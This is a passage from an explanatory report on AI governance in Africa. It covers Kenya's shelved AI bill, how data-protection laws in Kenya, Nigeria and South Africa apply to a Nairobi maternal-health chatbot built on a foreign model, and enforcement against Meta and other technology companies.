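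According to a commentary on the bill by the Nairobi law firm Oraro, a "provider" is anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name or trademark. A "deployer" is anyone who puts a system into service or uses it under their own authority, except for private use. As under the EU's AI Act, the non-profit in Nairobi would be both a provider and a deployer.

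Unlike the strategies, the bill assigned duties to both roles, and most were the same for each. The table below applies them to the non-profit, assuming that regulations would class its health service as high-risk.

| Duty | Who bears it | Could the non-profit do it with a hosted model? | Maximum criminal penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before deployment and reduce them, including through human oversight | Provider or deployer | Yes for the service, only partly for the model | 5 million shillings, two years in prison, or both; the offence names whoever deploys |
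| Assess the effect on human rights before deployment | Provider or deployer | Yes | No separate offence |
| Keep records of inputs, training datasets, outputs and performance for five years | Provider or deployer | Inputs and outputs, but not the model's training datasets | No separate offence |
| Disclose the system's purpose, limits, degree of automation and measures against bias | Provider or deployer | Mostly, with help from the model's maker on bias | 1 million shillings, six months, or both |
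| Report on compliance every year | Provider of a high-risk system | Yes for the service | 1 million shillings, six months, or both |
| Assess job losses where the system is likely to affect employment | Provider or deployer | Yes | 5 million shillings, two years, or both |

The word "or" leaves it unclear whether both parties must perform each duty or either may. If both must, the non-profit has to keep training records that only the American company has. If either may, each can say it expected the other to do it. The EU's AI Act mostly avoids this problem by giving model makers, system providers and deployers separate lists of duties. A Kenyan regulator could have divided the duties through regulations, but the bill did not require this.

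The text had other drafting problems. It defines a "user" as anyone who interacts with an AI system or is affected by one, and then requires the "user" to provide human review of important automated decisions. Read literally, this would require the pregnant woman to provide human review of decisions about herself. The penalty clause refers to offences "under section 34", but clause 34 only requires public bodies to comply, and the offences are in clause 35. Oraro describes the ethical guidelines as non-binding, but clause 35 makes it a crime to breach them if the breach leads to bias, discrimination or harm, so in those cases they are binding in effect. Senators could have corrected all of this in committee. If they had not, a defendant could have used these flaws to contest a charge, since courts tend to read criminal provisions strictly.

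### Could the bill reach the American company?

Kenyan lawyers disagreed about which businesses the country's AI bill would cover. Bowmans' *Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026), an analysis from a law firm that advises businesses, interpreted the bill as covering any business that operates AI systems in Kenya, expressly including multinational and cross-border operators.

*The Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*, a University of Nairobi briefing paper by Lyla Latif (2026), reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Latif argues that the bill's definitions assume some presence or legal personality in Kenya, and that its enforcement powers can only be used against someone there. On this reading, a Kenyan bank that builds a credit-scoring system on a foreign language model has duties as a deployer, but the model's maker has none.

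The definitions are worded more openly than Latif suggests. Neither the definition of "provider" nor that of "deployer" contains the words "in Kenya", and a hosted language model seems to fit the bill's broad description of artificial intelligence. The American company might therefore count as a provider. However, the heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, which the bill identifies largely by the sector that uses them. The company would have a good argument that it sells a general model, and that the high-risk system is the health service the non-profit built with it.

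The EU's AI Act rules out that argument by having a separate category for general-purpose models. The bill has no such category, which Latif calls the bill's most significant structural gap. This gap matters more than the dispute over territory, because even a company with a large office in Nairobi could make the same argument.

Latif proposes to fill the gap with *effects-based jurisdiction*, the principle that a state may regulate conduct abroad that has effects at home. If Kenyan deployers used a foreign provider's system in high-risk settings, the provider would have to register with the Commissioner, supply technical documentation and submit to assessments of its Kenya-facing deployments. Kenya has already applied the principle to tax. In 2020 it began taxing digital companies' revenue from Kenyan users, even if the companies had no local office, and it has since replaced that tax with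 another based on the same principle.

The comparison with tax is stronger support for Kenya's legal right to act than for its ability to do so. A tax authority can partly check a company's Kenyan revenue against payment records, but a safety regulator depends on the company to supply test results. A company owes tax only if it earns money in Kenya, whereas documenting a model for a new regulator could cost more than the company earns there.

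Latif also points out that the bill creates no right to damages. A person whom an AI system wrongly refuses a loan could ask for an explanation and a human review, but could not use the bill to sue for the loss. Latif would add such a right and, in high-risk cases, make the provider or deployer prove that it was not at fault. That would help the woman near Kisumu considerably, since she has no way of finding out how the model failed. (Latif cites the EU's AI Liability Directive as a model here, but the European Commission withdrew that proposal in 2025. The EU's revised rules on defective products, which Latif also cites, do cover software.)

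### Penalties too harsh for some and too light for others

The most serious offences carried a fine of up to five million shillings, just under 40,000 US dollars. Oraro considered the punishments proportionate and strong enough to deter offences. *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that the Senate's ICT committee thought them too harsh and feared that heavy fines, criminal liability and constant compliance work would push local developers out of a young market.

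The maximum fine would bankrupt the hypothetical non-profit but be a minor expense for the American company. The annual compliance report, the only duty the bill gave to providers alone, carried the lower maximum fine of one million shillings. Company directors could also be prosecuted if they knew of an offence and failed to exercise due diligence.

The bill did allow the Commissioner to impose administrative fines at levels to be set by regulation. Regulations could have tied the fines to a company's size, which would have partly addressed both the committee's complaint and Latif's.

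### Shelving the bill

News that the committee had rejected the bill came on 16 October. On 4 December, Whitehead (2026), in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*, reported that the committee had advised the Senate not to proceed with the bill and to wait for a national policy before legislating on AI. The bill had earlier reached the second-reading stage without a recorded vote, according to *The Artificial Intelligence Bill*, a page on the Kenyan parliamentary tracker Mzalendo. The committee's advice does not bind the full Senate, but a bill introduced by an individual senator seldom gets far when the committee reviewing it is opposed.

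Kenya's policy on AI and other emerging technologies is still a draft. The ICT ministry opened it for comment on 21 July and closed the consultation on 4 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy opened consultation on draft* (2026). Two weeks is a short time for a clinic or a patients' group to respond to a national framework. The ministry's *Call for Comments on the Draft Kenya Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging* (2026) lists innovation, infrastructure, skills and "strategic autonomy" among the policy's aims.

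There are good reasons to settle the policy first. Kenya's central bank, insurance regulator, communications authority and data commissioner all have some claim to supervise AI, and Latif, who wants a law, found no procedure in the bill for resolving conflicts between them and the new Commissioner. The bill also gave the central bank and the insurance regulator no seats on its advisory committee, although lending is one of the most AI-intensive parts of the economy. The draft policy instead plans to reform existing laws, which would add AI rules to the regimes that already govern each sector, according to *Kenya's AI governance framework continues to take shape* (Issaias and Khaoma, 2026). Issaias and Khaoma are lawyers at Bowmans, so this is again a view from a firm with business clients. The policy's approach also follows the African Union's advice to begin with the laws a country already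 has.

Waiting has risks too, because organisations are adopting AI in the meantime. In October, the Kenya National Chamber of Commerce and Industry and Akili AI surveyed organisations and found that 99% used AI in some form, four in five had nobody responsible for its risks, and three in four had no formal AI policy (allAfrica, *Four in Five Kenyan Organisations Surveyed Have No One Formally Responsible for AI Risks*, 2026). The 214 respondents were attending a business summit or a cybersecurity summit, so the 99% figure almost certainly overstates AI use across Kenya. But people at a cybersecurity summit should be more alert to risk than most, so the four-in-five figure is harder to dismiss.

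Until a new law takes effect, the Data Protection Act applies when a service mishandles a patient's personal data, but it was not written for a service that gives her the wrong medical advice.

*CIPESA Urges Kenya to Align and Strengthen Its Draft AI Policy* (Kambua, 2026) describes a submission from CIPESA, a civil-society group that works on internet policy in eastern and southern Africa. CIPESA wants the policy to align more closely with regional and international frameworks and to protect human rights more firmly. The committee's sequence makes sense if the policy arrives soon and assigns specific duties. If the policy only repeats that AI should be ethical and accountable, Kenya will have given up a flawed allocation of duties without replacing it.

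A short law might have been easier to defend than either the full bill or no law at all. It could have required every high-risk deployer to name a responsible person and report serious accidents, and left the contested classifications until later. Those two duties cost little to meet, so the committee's reported objections to penalties and compliance burdens hardly apply to them.

### Borrowing from Europe

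Much of the opposition to Kenya's bill concerned where its ideas came from. One of its stated aims was to align with the EU's AI Act, according to The Standard's *Karen Nyamu sponsors bill to regulate use of AI*, and Bowmans described it as partly modelled on that law. The Standard's opinion article *Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill should encourage innovation, not suffocate it* argued that the bill imported burdens suited to far more advanced economies, and gave the hypothetical example of a student with a small digital project facing rules meant for billion-dollar companies.

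The example is half right. A student who only uses AI privately to write code would be exempt, but one who launched an app under her own name would be a provider. Even if the app were low-risk, she would have to disclose its purpose, limits and measures against bias, and could face up to six months in prison if she didn't.

Yilma and co-authors similarly criticize the continental strategy for borrowing foreign frameworks, and its text partly supports them. The strategy names the EU's AI Act and Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act among the best practices that African governance should consider, recommends UNESCO's method of impact assessment, and takes its list of threats posed by generative AI from a British government paper. The Canadian bill died in Parliament in January 2025 without becoming law.

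However, common rules have practical advantages for small markets. A provider that has already documented its model for EU regulators can send much the same file to Kenyan regulators at little extra cost. If Kenya, Ghana and Rwanda each demanded a different format, the company would have more reason to ignore all three. Akana and King'ori expect fragmented rules to be a problem for the AU and its members. The AU strategy proposes model laws that each state could adapt to its own needs.

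Kenya's bill also copied only part of the EU's AI law. It adopted the risk tiers and many of the duties for high-risk systems, which in Kenya would fall mainly on local organisations. It left out the chapter on general-purpose models, which binds companies such as OpenAI and Google. Including that chapter would have been fairer to the non-profit but, as Latif acknowledges, would not have given Kenya the EU's leverage. Latif points to South Korea, whose AI law took effect in January 2026 and places duties on foreign operators that serve Korean users, but South Korea is a much richer market than Kenya.

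Kenya's AI bill also borrows from domestic law. A budget clause gives a decision to the "Data Commissioner", an official with no role in that budget, which looks like a leftover from Kenya's Data Protection Act. Copying from a neighbour's laws or one's own can cause the same problem as copying from EU law if nobody checks whether the duty fits the official who receives it.

Even with common rules, the messaging service would still need Swahili tests, and neither the continental strategy nor Kenya's bill specifies who should pay for them.

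## What do data-protection laws already require of deployers?

Kenya has no AI law, but the non-profit in Nairobi already has legal duties to the women who text it. Most of these duties come from the *Data Protection Act* (2019), which never mentions artificial intelligence but covers any information about an identifiable person, including a message about blurred vision from a known phone number.

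The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, counted 39 African countries with data-protection laws in about 2024. Of these, 33 had an authority to enforce the law, and 35 recognised a right not to be subject to decisions made entirely by machines. By contrast, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Africa's Data Protection Reforms*, published in March 2026, found no AI-specific law on the continent governing high-risk systems.

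Analysts at the Forum call this regulating AI through the "backdoor", according to TechCabal's *Why African countries are using data protection laws as backdoor*. Countries do it mostly for practical reasons, since many AI services depend on personal data and an authority that already handles data complaints can act on an AI system without waiting for parliament. In 2023, for example, Senegal's authority refused to let an employer monitor staff with facial recognition.

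### Who is the controller?

A *data controller* decides why and how to process personal data, and a *data processor* handles the data on the controller's behalf. (South African law calls them the "responsible party" and the "operator".) The role depends on what an organisation does with the data, so the same company can be a processor for one use and a controller for another.

The non-profit is a controller because it chose to answer pregnancy questions and decided what data to collect from the women and which model would receive it. The American company is normally its processor, since it follows the non-profit's instructions when it turns each message into a reply. The cloud firm in Ireland works for the American company. Under Kenya's *Data Protection (General) Regulations* (2022), a processor needs the controller's authorisation before it brings in another firm, and it remains answerable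 to the controller for what that firm does.

If the American company kept the women's messages to train its next model, it would be using them for its own purpose. Section 42 of Kenya's Act treats a processor that departs from its instructions as a controller for that processing. Monitoring for misuse is harder to classify, because a provider that scans messages for signs of weapons research is doing useful safety work that the non-profit did not ask for. The contract can resolve this by including such monitoring in the instructions, though a provider that alone decides what to look for and how long to keep the messages still looks a lot like a controller.

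A company that only publishes an open-weight model receives none of the women's messages. If the non-profit ran such a model on its own machines, the publisher would be neither controller nor processor for the service, and the non-profit would have nobody to share these duties with.

Liability for damage depends on these roles. Under section 65, a controller is liable for damage that unlawful processing causes, unless it proves that it was in no way responsible. A processor is liable only if it broke a duty directed specifically at processors or went against the controller's lawful instructions. Suppose a thief copies the messages from the American company's servers. If the company had met its own duties and followed its instructions, the women could claim only from the non-profit, which might prove that it was in no way responsible either. If the company had kept the messages for training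 without permission, the women could claim from it as a controller.

Section 4 applies the Act to foreign controllers and processors that handle the data of people located in Kenya. It therefore covers the American company in either role, without the argument over territory that surrounded the AI bill. South Africa's *Protection of Personal Information Act* (2013) covers a foreign responsible party only if it uses equipment or other means inside the country, which a company with servers in Ireland could deny doing.

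Kenyan law also requires a written contract between controller and processor. The contract must describe the data and the purpose, set out the controller's instructions, require the processor to keep the data confidential and secure and to delete or return it at the end, and let the controller audit and inspect. In practice, a small charity has to find a provider whose standard contract already includes these terms.

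Kenya's Act, like the AI bill, contains an ambiguous "or". It places many duties, including notices and impact assessments, on "a data controller or data processor" without settling which of the two must act. Nigeria's Data Protection Act (2023) assigns both notices and impact assessments to the controller alone. The non-profit would be wise to assume that these duties fall on it in Kenya, as it is the only party in contact with the women.

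### The deployer's duties

The three countries' laws cover much the same ground. The table lists the main provisions for a deployer that handles health data.

| Duty | Kenya | Nigeria | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful basis | Sections 30 and 44–46 | Sections 25 and 30 | Sections 11 and 26–27 |
| Notice | Section 29 | Section 27 | Section 18 |
| Registration | Section 18 | Section 44, for organisations "of major importance" | Section 55, for the organisation's information officer |
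| Impact assessment | Section 31 | Section 28 | In regulations from 2018, not in the Act |
| Solely automated decisions | Section 35 | Section 37 | Section 71 |
| Security | Sections 41–42 | Section 39 | Sections 19 and 21 |
| Breach reporting | Section 43 | Section 40 | Section 22 |
| Transfers abroad | Sections 48–49 | Sections 41–43 | Section 72 |

An organisation may process personal data only if it has a lawful basis from a fixed list, which includes consent, a contract with the person and a legal obligation. Health data need a further justification. In Kenya, a health-care provider must take responsibility for the processing, or someone with a duty of confidentiality must carry it out. The non-profit should qualify if a licensed provider takes responsibility for its nurses. A start-up that launched the same chatbot without clinical staff might not qualify.

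**Notice.** Before collecting data, the non-profit must tell each woman, as far as practicable, why it wants the data, who else will receive it, how it will be protected and what her rights are. Nigeria's law also requires controllers to disclose automated decision-making and its likely consequences. The notice will not fit in a standard text message, which holds 160 characters. Where a service relies on consent, Kenya's regulations allow it to give the necessary information orally or in a recording. This would suit a clinic that enrols women in person, some of whom cannot read.

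Kenya exempts organisations with fewer than ten employees and a turnover below five million shillings from registration, unless they provide patient care or financial services or run schools. The *Data Protection (Registration of Data Controllers and Data Processors) Regulations* (2022) set charities' fees at 4,000 shillings (about 31 dollars) to register and 2,000 shillings to renew every two years. Applicants state on the form which countries will receive the data, so the regulator could use the register to see which Kenyan services depend on foreign processors.

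Kenya requires a *data protection impact assessment* whenever processing is likely to create a high risk. The assessment describes the planned processing, tests whether it is necessary, and sets out the risks to people and the measures against them. The General Regulations list sensitive data, large-scale processing and innovative uses of technology among the triggers, and the messaging service involves all three.

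The non-profit must submit its assessment 60 days before it starts. If it hears nothing in that time, the law treats the assessment as approved and the non-profit may begin. The commissioner's office has long been short of money and staff, according to a report that the IAPP cites. A deployer could therefore receive approval without anyone having read its assessment, so funders should not treat such approval as evidence of safety.

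Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa all give people some protection against fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. In Kenya, the deployer must notify the person in writing, and she can ask it to reconsider or to make a new decision with human involvement. Nigeria's law lets people contest the decision. South Africa's rule covers only automated processing intended to profile a person, such as her creditworthiness or health.

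A refused loan is clearly a decision. Texting a pregnant woman that headaches are common is closer to advice, since she still chooses what to do. But the software in Nairobi also determines whether her message goes to a nurse, and she could die if it doesn't. Section 35 seems more likely to cover that decision than the advice. Even then, a right to ask for reconsideration is of little use to someone with pre-eclampsia, who needs the nurse within hours.

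**Security.** The law requires deployers to take technical and organisational security measures in proportion to the risk. Kenya's Act mentions encryption and *pseudonymisation*, which means replacing identifying details with a code and keeping the key separately. The non-profit could remove phone numbers before sending messages to Ireland, because the model does not need them to write a reply. It would still have to check the text of the messages for names and villages. Nigeria's law expressly takes account of the cost of safeguards relative to the organisation's size.

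**Breach reporting.** If an outsider obtains personal data and there is a real risk of harm, a Kenyan controller must notify the commissioner within 72 hours and then notify the people affected. A processor should alert the controller within 48 hours where practicable. Nigeria also gives controllers 72 hours, while South Africa requires notice "as soon as reasonably possible".

Under Kenya's regulations, exposing certain kinds of data automatically counts as a real risk when the data is linked to a full name or identification number. The list includes HIV treatment, mental illness and abortion but not pregnancy, so the non-profit might have to judge whether a leak of maternity questions met the general test. None of these rules covers dangerous replies, so the service could send its 14 wrong answers a day for a year without having a breach to report.

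**Transfers abroad.** Because the model runs in Ireland, every message the non-profit forwards to it leaves Kenya. The regulations presume that a country has adequate safeguards if it has ratified the African Union's Malabo Convention or has a reciprocal agreement with Kenya. Ireland cannot qualify through the convention, which is for African states. The non-profit would probably rely on a contract that binds the recipient to equivalent protection, or on its own documented assessment. It would also need to forbid the recipient from transferring the data onward, for example to the United States, without permission.

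Primary and secondary health-care providers must also process patients' data in Kenya or keep at least one copy there. The non-profit's logs in Nairobi should satisfy that rule.

Consent is the harder requirement. Section 49 allows sensitive data to be processed outside Kenya only with the person's consent, and the regulations do not treat consent as free if the person cannot refuse without detriment. A pregnant woman who must let her data be transferred to Ireland or lose the service has little freedom to refuse. The non-profit would therefore need to offer her an alternative, such as sending her questions straight to a nurse in Nairobi. This is probably the most expensive consequence of data-protection law for the service, and also one of the most useful, because the alternative would still work if the provider cut off access.

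### Kenya's guidance on AI

The Office of the Data Protection Commissioner applied these duties to AI in a July 2026 guidance note. The note defines an AI deployer as an entity that uses an AI system in its operations to process personal data or to produce outputs or decisions affecting people. The definition applies regardless of who built the system, so both the non-profit and a clinic that subscribes to a finished chatbot are deployers.

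Before using another company's model, a deployer must determine and record whether that company is a processor, a controller or a *joint controller*, which decides the purpose of the processing together with the deployer. A contract with a processor must require it to help with impact assessments and with people's requests about their data, and must include the usual terms on security and deletion. The deployer should also check that the vendor has registered in Kenya if the law requires it to.

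In the guidance's example, a private hospital network is buying an AI system to help with triage. Before signing, it obtains documents from the vendor on the model's architecture, the data it needs and how its results can be explained. A deployer "shall not accept" a system that cannot be shown to comply with the Act. This rule strengthens the negotiating position of a hospital with several bidders, but it may leave a charity that depends on one frontier model with no service to offer.

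Under the guidance, anyone who develops or uses a generative model should also document the lawful basis for any personal data used to train or adapt it, test whether it reveals such data, and reduce the risk of false statements about identifiable people. The impact assessment should cover *memorisation*, where a model reproduces parts of its training data. The non-profit can test the service's replies for leaks, but only the American company can document the original training data. The guidance defines a "foundation model provider" as a separate role but lists no separate duties for it, relying largely on the deployer to allocate responsibilities by contract.

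The note contains two checklists. The first has nine groups of questions to answer before processing starts, on matters such as purpose, third parties, transfers and whether anyone has tested the system for accuracy and fairness. If any answer is unsatisfactory, the deployer must fix the problem or document a safeguard before going ahead. The second has 14 items for checking compliance more generally, and adds staff training, continuing audits, and age checks and parental consent where children may use the system.

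An annex sorts 12 common uses of AI by whether they need an impact assessment. Eight do, three do unless a documented review finds the risk is low, and one is exempt.

| Assessment needed? | Uses listed |
|---|---|
| Yes | Credit scoring; health diagnostics using patient records; facial recognition of customers; content recommendation; student assessment; recruitment; payment-fraud detection; monitoring employees' productivity |
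| Unless a review finds low risk | Generative chatbot with no personal data input; internal spam filter; translation of anonymised text |
| No | Predictive maintenance of industrial equipment, with no personal data |

The messaging service isn't on the list, but it still needs an assessment under the regulations because it handles health data. The chatbot entry calls for some caution, because even if a clinic launches a bot only to give opening hours, someone will soon type in her symptoms.

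### Is the guidance binding?

The guidance is not legislation, although it is worded as a "minimum standard" and mostly uses "shall". Section 74 of Kenya's Data Protection Act lets the commissioner issue guidelines, while the minister has the power to make regulations. The commissioner's enforcement notices must identify a provision of the Act that someone has broken. A deployer that ignored only the requirements the guidance adds to the Act, such as an AI governance committee or a register of AI incidents, would have a good argument that it had broken no law.

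Ignoring the note would still be unwise. Much of it restates binding duties, and it shows how the commissioner, who decides complaints, interprets the rest. For instance, the regulations define an automated decision as one made without any human involvement, so a deployer could fall outside the definition by having a clerk click "approve". Under the commissioner's definition, a decision still counts as automated unless the human involvement is *meaningful*. A company that disagreed could appeal to the High Court.

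The note is also inconsistent about data protection officers, who monitor an organisation's compliance. One table makes an officer mandatory for health AI, but elsewhere the note calls one "strongly advisable", and the Act says only that organisations "may" appoint one. The note's checklist has deployers keep the impact assessment for inspection, although section 31 of the Act requires them to submit it. Where the note and the Act differ, deployers should follow the Act.

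### Reforms in seven countries

Several governments are rewriting their data-protection laws, partly because of AI. The table compares seven of them, as the Future of Privacy Forum described them in March 2026.

| Country | Stage | Main changes for deployers and foreign providers |
|---|---|---|
| Angola | Draft revision, opened for comment in March 2025 | Rights to explanations and human participation in AI decisions; rules on credit scoring; criminal penalties for unauthorised data scraping |
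| Botswana | New Act in 2024 | Direct duties for processors; impact assessments; limits on subcontracting |
| Ghana | Bill from October 2025 | Explainable and contestable automated decisions; personal data as the individual's property; a preference for keeping data in Ghana |
| Kenya | Amendments under negotiation | Proof of local company registration before a foreign firm registers as a controller or processor |
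| Mauritius | Reform planned | Closer alignment with African Union and EU standards, to attract outsourcing work |
| Nigeria | Two bills pending | Local offices for social media companies; registration and yearly impact assessments for app developers |
| Seychelles | New Act in 2023 | Joint liability for processors; mandatory contracts; impact assessments |

Only Angola's draft has a section devoted to AI. It would ban AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities and require organisations to disclose AI use where it isn't obvious. Ghana's bill would regulate every new technology that processes personal data, which makes it less likely to become outdated but leaves more for the regulator to interpret. The bill's preference for local data storage could make hosted foreign models difficult to use, although it makes an exception where local storage would impair a business's operations.

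Botswana and Seychelles gave processors duties of their own, a less conspicuous change that may matter more for foreign AI services. Botswana's 2018 law treated processors merely as the controller's agents. Under its new law, an AI company acting as a processor can no longer leave compliance entirely to its customer. Seychelles kept a limited territorial scope, which will weaken the effect on companies abroad.

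The Kenyan and Nigerian proposals on local presence would give regulators someone to serve with an order, making it easier to hold a company to account for a data leak. But a company with staff in Abuja is also easier to pressure into removing a critic's posts, and Nigerian governments have previously banned social media platforms on security grounds. Civil-society groups also object that a privacy law is the wrong place for a rule about offices.

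### What data-protection law misses

Kenya's annex exempts industrial maintenance from assessment because it involves no personal data, which is correct as data-protection law. But an AI system that misses a failing boiler could kill the people working beside it, and a farming chatbot that recommends ten times the safe dose of pesticide can cause harm even if it has no personal data about the user. A privacy regulator has no obvious grounds to act in either case.

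Dangerous capabilities are largely outside data-protection law too. A model could help someone design a pathogen even if its developer had a lawful basis for every personal record in the training data. The non-profit's impact assessment would not reveal this problem, because it concerns the risks of processing the women's data. If someone used the same model to break into a hospital's network, the hospital would have to report the breach, but the breach rules would not require the provider to report what its model could do.

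Data-protection laws are less clear about a model's quality. They require personal data to be accurate, and the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner applies that rule to inferences about a person. If the model wrote that a particular woman's symptoms showed no sign of pre-eclampsia, she could argue that this was false information about her health and claim compensation under section 65. If it wrote that headaches are usually harmless in pregnancy, the statement might do her the same harm, but it would not be about her in particular. Nigeria's law might offer more protection, since section 24 imposes a "duty of care" on controllers and processors in respect of data processing, but a court would have to decide whether that covers bad advice. None of the three laws sets a standard for how well a model must understand Swahili.

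Harm to a group is difficult to detect from individual complaints. TechCabal describes a 2025 study of ten credit-scoring algorithms in Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa that found consistent bias against businesses led by women. At one large Nigerian lender, women's approval rate was 23% lower although their repayment record was 17% better, but each woman would have seen only her own refusal. Kenya's regulations require fully automated decisions to be free of discriminatory effects, and the commissioner can investigate without a complaint, but someone first has to compare results across thousands of applicants. That comparison is harder for the messaging service, which may give worse answers to women who mix Dholuo, a language spoken around Kisumu, into their Swahili. The service has no reason to record which language each woman grew up speaking, and the rule against collecting unnecessary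 data discourages it from asking.

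## What has enforcement against foreign and local companies achieved?

Nigeria, Kenya, South Africa and Uganda have tried to enforce data-protection or consumer law against large foreign technology companies. They announced penalties of up to $220 million, but there is little sign that the companies paid them. Most of the cases concern social media or biometrics, and none in the table below is about what an AI model told somebody. They are therefore indirect evidence of how a regulator would fare against the American company behind the messaging service.

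| Target and country | Order or claim | Penalty announced | Collected | Change in conduct | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta and WhatsApp, Nigeria (consumer regulator) | Restore users' control over their data | $220 million | No sign of payment | Unclear | In settlement talks, September 2026 |
| Meta, Nigeria (data regulator) | Eight orders on consent, transfers and other matters | $32.8 million | Nothing | General promises; an awareness programme | Settled, November 2025 |
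| Facebook Nigeria (advertising regulator) | Stop showing unapproved adverts | ₦60 billion, about $37 million | Nothing | None required | Court voided the penalty, June 2026 |
| Meta, Nigeria (users' suit in Lagos) | Stop unlawful profiling and prove compliance | $100,000 in damages | Unclear | Proof due 20 November 2026 | Open to appeal |
| Meta, Nigeria (suit in Imo State) | $25 million claimed | None | Nothing | None required | Dismissed, September 2026 |
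| WhatsApp, South Africa | Correct its privacy terms | None | Nothing due | Clearer information for users | Settled, November 2025 |
| Worldcoin, Kenya | Stop scanning irises; delete the data | None | Nothing due | Scanning stopped in August 2023 | Court ordered deletion, May 2025 |
| Google, Uganda | Register and document data transfers | None | Nothing due | Unclear | Deadline passed, August 2025 |
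| Glovo, Morocco | End exclusive contracts with restaurants | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Capped commissions; payments for couriers | Monitored settlement, July 2025 |
| MultiChoice Nigeria | Correct its data practices | ₦766.2 million, about $500,000 | Unclear | Unclear | Fined, July 2025 |
| A school, a lender and a nightspot, Kenya | Stop misusing photographs and contact details | 9.4 million shillings in total | Unclear | Unclear | Fined, September 2023 |
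| Justice department, South Africa | Renew lapsed security software | 5 million rand | Unclear | Unclear | Fined, July 2023 |

### Is there a case about an AI model?

The closest African case concerns the algorithm that chooses what Facebook users see. In 2021, gunmen in Ethiopia killed Abrham Meareg's father, who had been attacked in Facebook posts. Meareg and others sued Meta in Nairobi the following year, arguing that the company's algorithm had promoted hateful posts. In April 2025, Kenya's High Court held that it could hear the claim even though Meta is an American company. The ruling did not decide whether the algorithm had contributed to the killing.

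The Nigeria Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes organisations that make automated decisions without the human review the law requires, a practice it calls "quite notorious" in credit scoring. The commission strongly suspects that many people have lost benefits without learning the real reason. It names no lender and announces no penalty in this passage.

Europe has gone somewhat further. Ireland's Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* lists an inquiry into the social network X over its use of Europeans' personal data to train generative AI. Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, partly over the data used to train ChatGPT, and the company said it would appeal. Both cases mainly concern personal data, not whether a model gives safe advice.

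Brazil's competition authority imposed a daily fine on Meta in a dispute over whether rival AI chatbots could operate on WhatsApp. MLex's *Meta says São Paulo court has suspended daily fine over WhatsApp, AI* (2026) reports that by the end of April 2026 a federal court had suspended the fine and ordered the two sides into conciliation. Even this case was about who could offer a chatbot, so a regulator investigating the reply to the woman near Kisumu would have little precedent to work from.

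### Nigeria's $220 million fine

The longest-running dispute in the table began in May 2021, when Nigeria's Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Commission (FCCPC) opened an inquiry into WhatsApp's new privacy policy. ABC News' *Nigeria fines Meta $220 million* reported that the inquiry ended in July 2024 with a fine on Meta, WhatsApp's owner. The FCCPC found that Meta had shared Nigerians' data without authorisation, denied them control over it, discriminated against them and abused its market dominance. Meta had offered a "remedy package", which the commission considered inadequate.

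Meta appealed to a specialist tribunal, which on 25 April 2025 backed the regulator on nearly every contested issue, according to the FCCPC (2025). The tribunal gave Meta 60 days to pay and added $35,000 for the cost of the investigation. Its other orders would have changed the product. According to Legit.ng's *WhatsApp, Meta To Pay $220 Million Fines As Tribunal Dismisses Appeal* (2025), Meta had to restore users' control over how it shared their data, return to its 2016 data-sharing arrangements, and stop linking WhatsApp data to Facebook without explicit consent. It also had to send the FCCPC a letter of compliance by 1 July.

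WhatsApp announced the next day that it would appeal and ask for a stay, which would suspend the ruling in the meantime (Nairametrics' *WhatsApp moves to stay tribunal's ruling, appeals FCCPC's $220 million fine* (2025)). Meta also threatened to withdraw services from Nigeria. The FCCPC called the threat a calculated attempt to turn public opinion against its decision and said that leaving would not cancel the company's obligations.

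The payment deadline passed in June 2025. Techpoint Africa's *Meta threatened to exit Nigeria over $220m fine* (2025) reported that two months later all three services were still running, the FCCPC had no update, and Meta did not answer questions about payment. In September 2026, Africa Intelligence's *Meta seeks settlement with Abuja following $220m fine* (2026) reported that Meta was negotiating out of court with the FCCPC after losing its first appeal. More than five years after the inquiry began, the fine is probably still at least partly unpaid, since Meta would have little left to negotiate if it had paid in full.

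### The data regulator's settlement with Meta

The Nigeria Data Protection Commission (NDPC) began a separate investigation in September 2023, after a privacy group petitioned it about advertising on Facebook and Instagram. On 18 February 2025, it ordered Meta to pay a "remedial fee" of $32.8 million and issued eight corrective orders. It had found, among other things, that Meta profiled users for advertising without their explicit consent and sent Nigerians' data abroad without approval.

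Meta went to the Federal High Court eight days later. It argued that the NDPC had denied it a fair hearing, and the NDPC replied that Meta had broken the rules for bringing such a challenge. The judge let the challenge proceed but refused to suspend the orders in the meantime, according to allAfrica's *$32.8 Million Fine Dispute* (2025). On 3 October, when the court was due to rule on these procedural arguments, the parties said they wanted to settle. They signed an agreement on 30 October, and the judge adopted it as the court's judgment on 3 November without making the terms public.

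Nigerian journalists later obtained certified copies. allAfrica's *Inside Nigeria's Deal to Write Off $32.8 Million Fine Against Meta* (2026) compares the settlement with the original orders. The main differences are below.

| February 2025 orders | October 2025 settlement |
|---|---|
| Obtain express and specific consent for behavioural advertising | Rely on "an appropriate lawful basis" |
| Assess how its algorithms affect human rights and democracy in Nigeria | Meet the law's general requirements for impact assessments |
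| Send no data abroad without the NDPC's approval | Have safeguards for transfers |
| Stop collecting data about people who do not use its services | No specific term |
| Link users to videos about harmful data processing | No such term |
| Give Nigerians opportunities similar to those of Europeans and Americans | No such term |
| Pay $32.8 million | No payment, except to the NDPC's lawyers |

Meta also promised to use its "best endeavours" to keep improving its technical and organisational measures. This commits it to trying hard, not to achieving a particular result, and the NDPC would struggle to prove a breach because the promise has no target or date. Neither party admitted wrongdoing, and the NDPC gave up the right to bring new proceedings over the same matters, though it can still act on future violations.

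The NDPC's spokesperson, Itunu Dosekun, defended the agreement as part of a broader policy of correcting breaches instead of relying on fines. He told the journalists that the aim was "to promote businesses, not to spoil businesses" while making sure that they respect privacy. He pointed to awareness campaigns on Meta's platforms and said the NDPC was working closely with the company on compliance. The NDPC's annual report also describes its approach as "restorative rather than punitive" and cites provisions of the law that favour warnings, remedial fees and amicable resolution.

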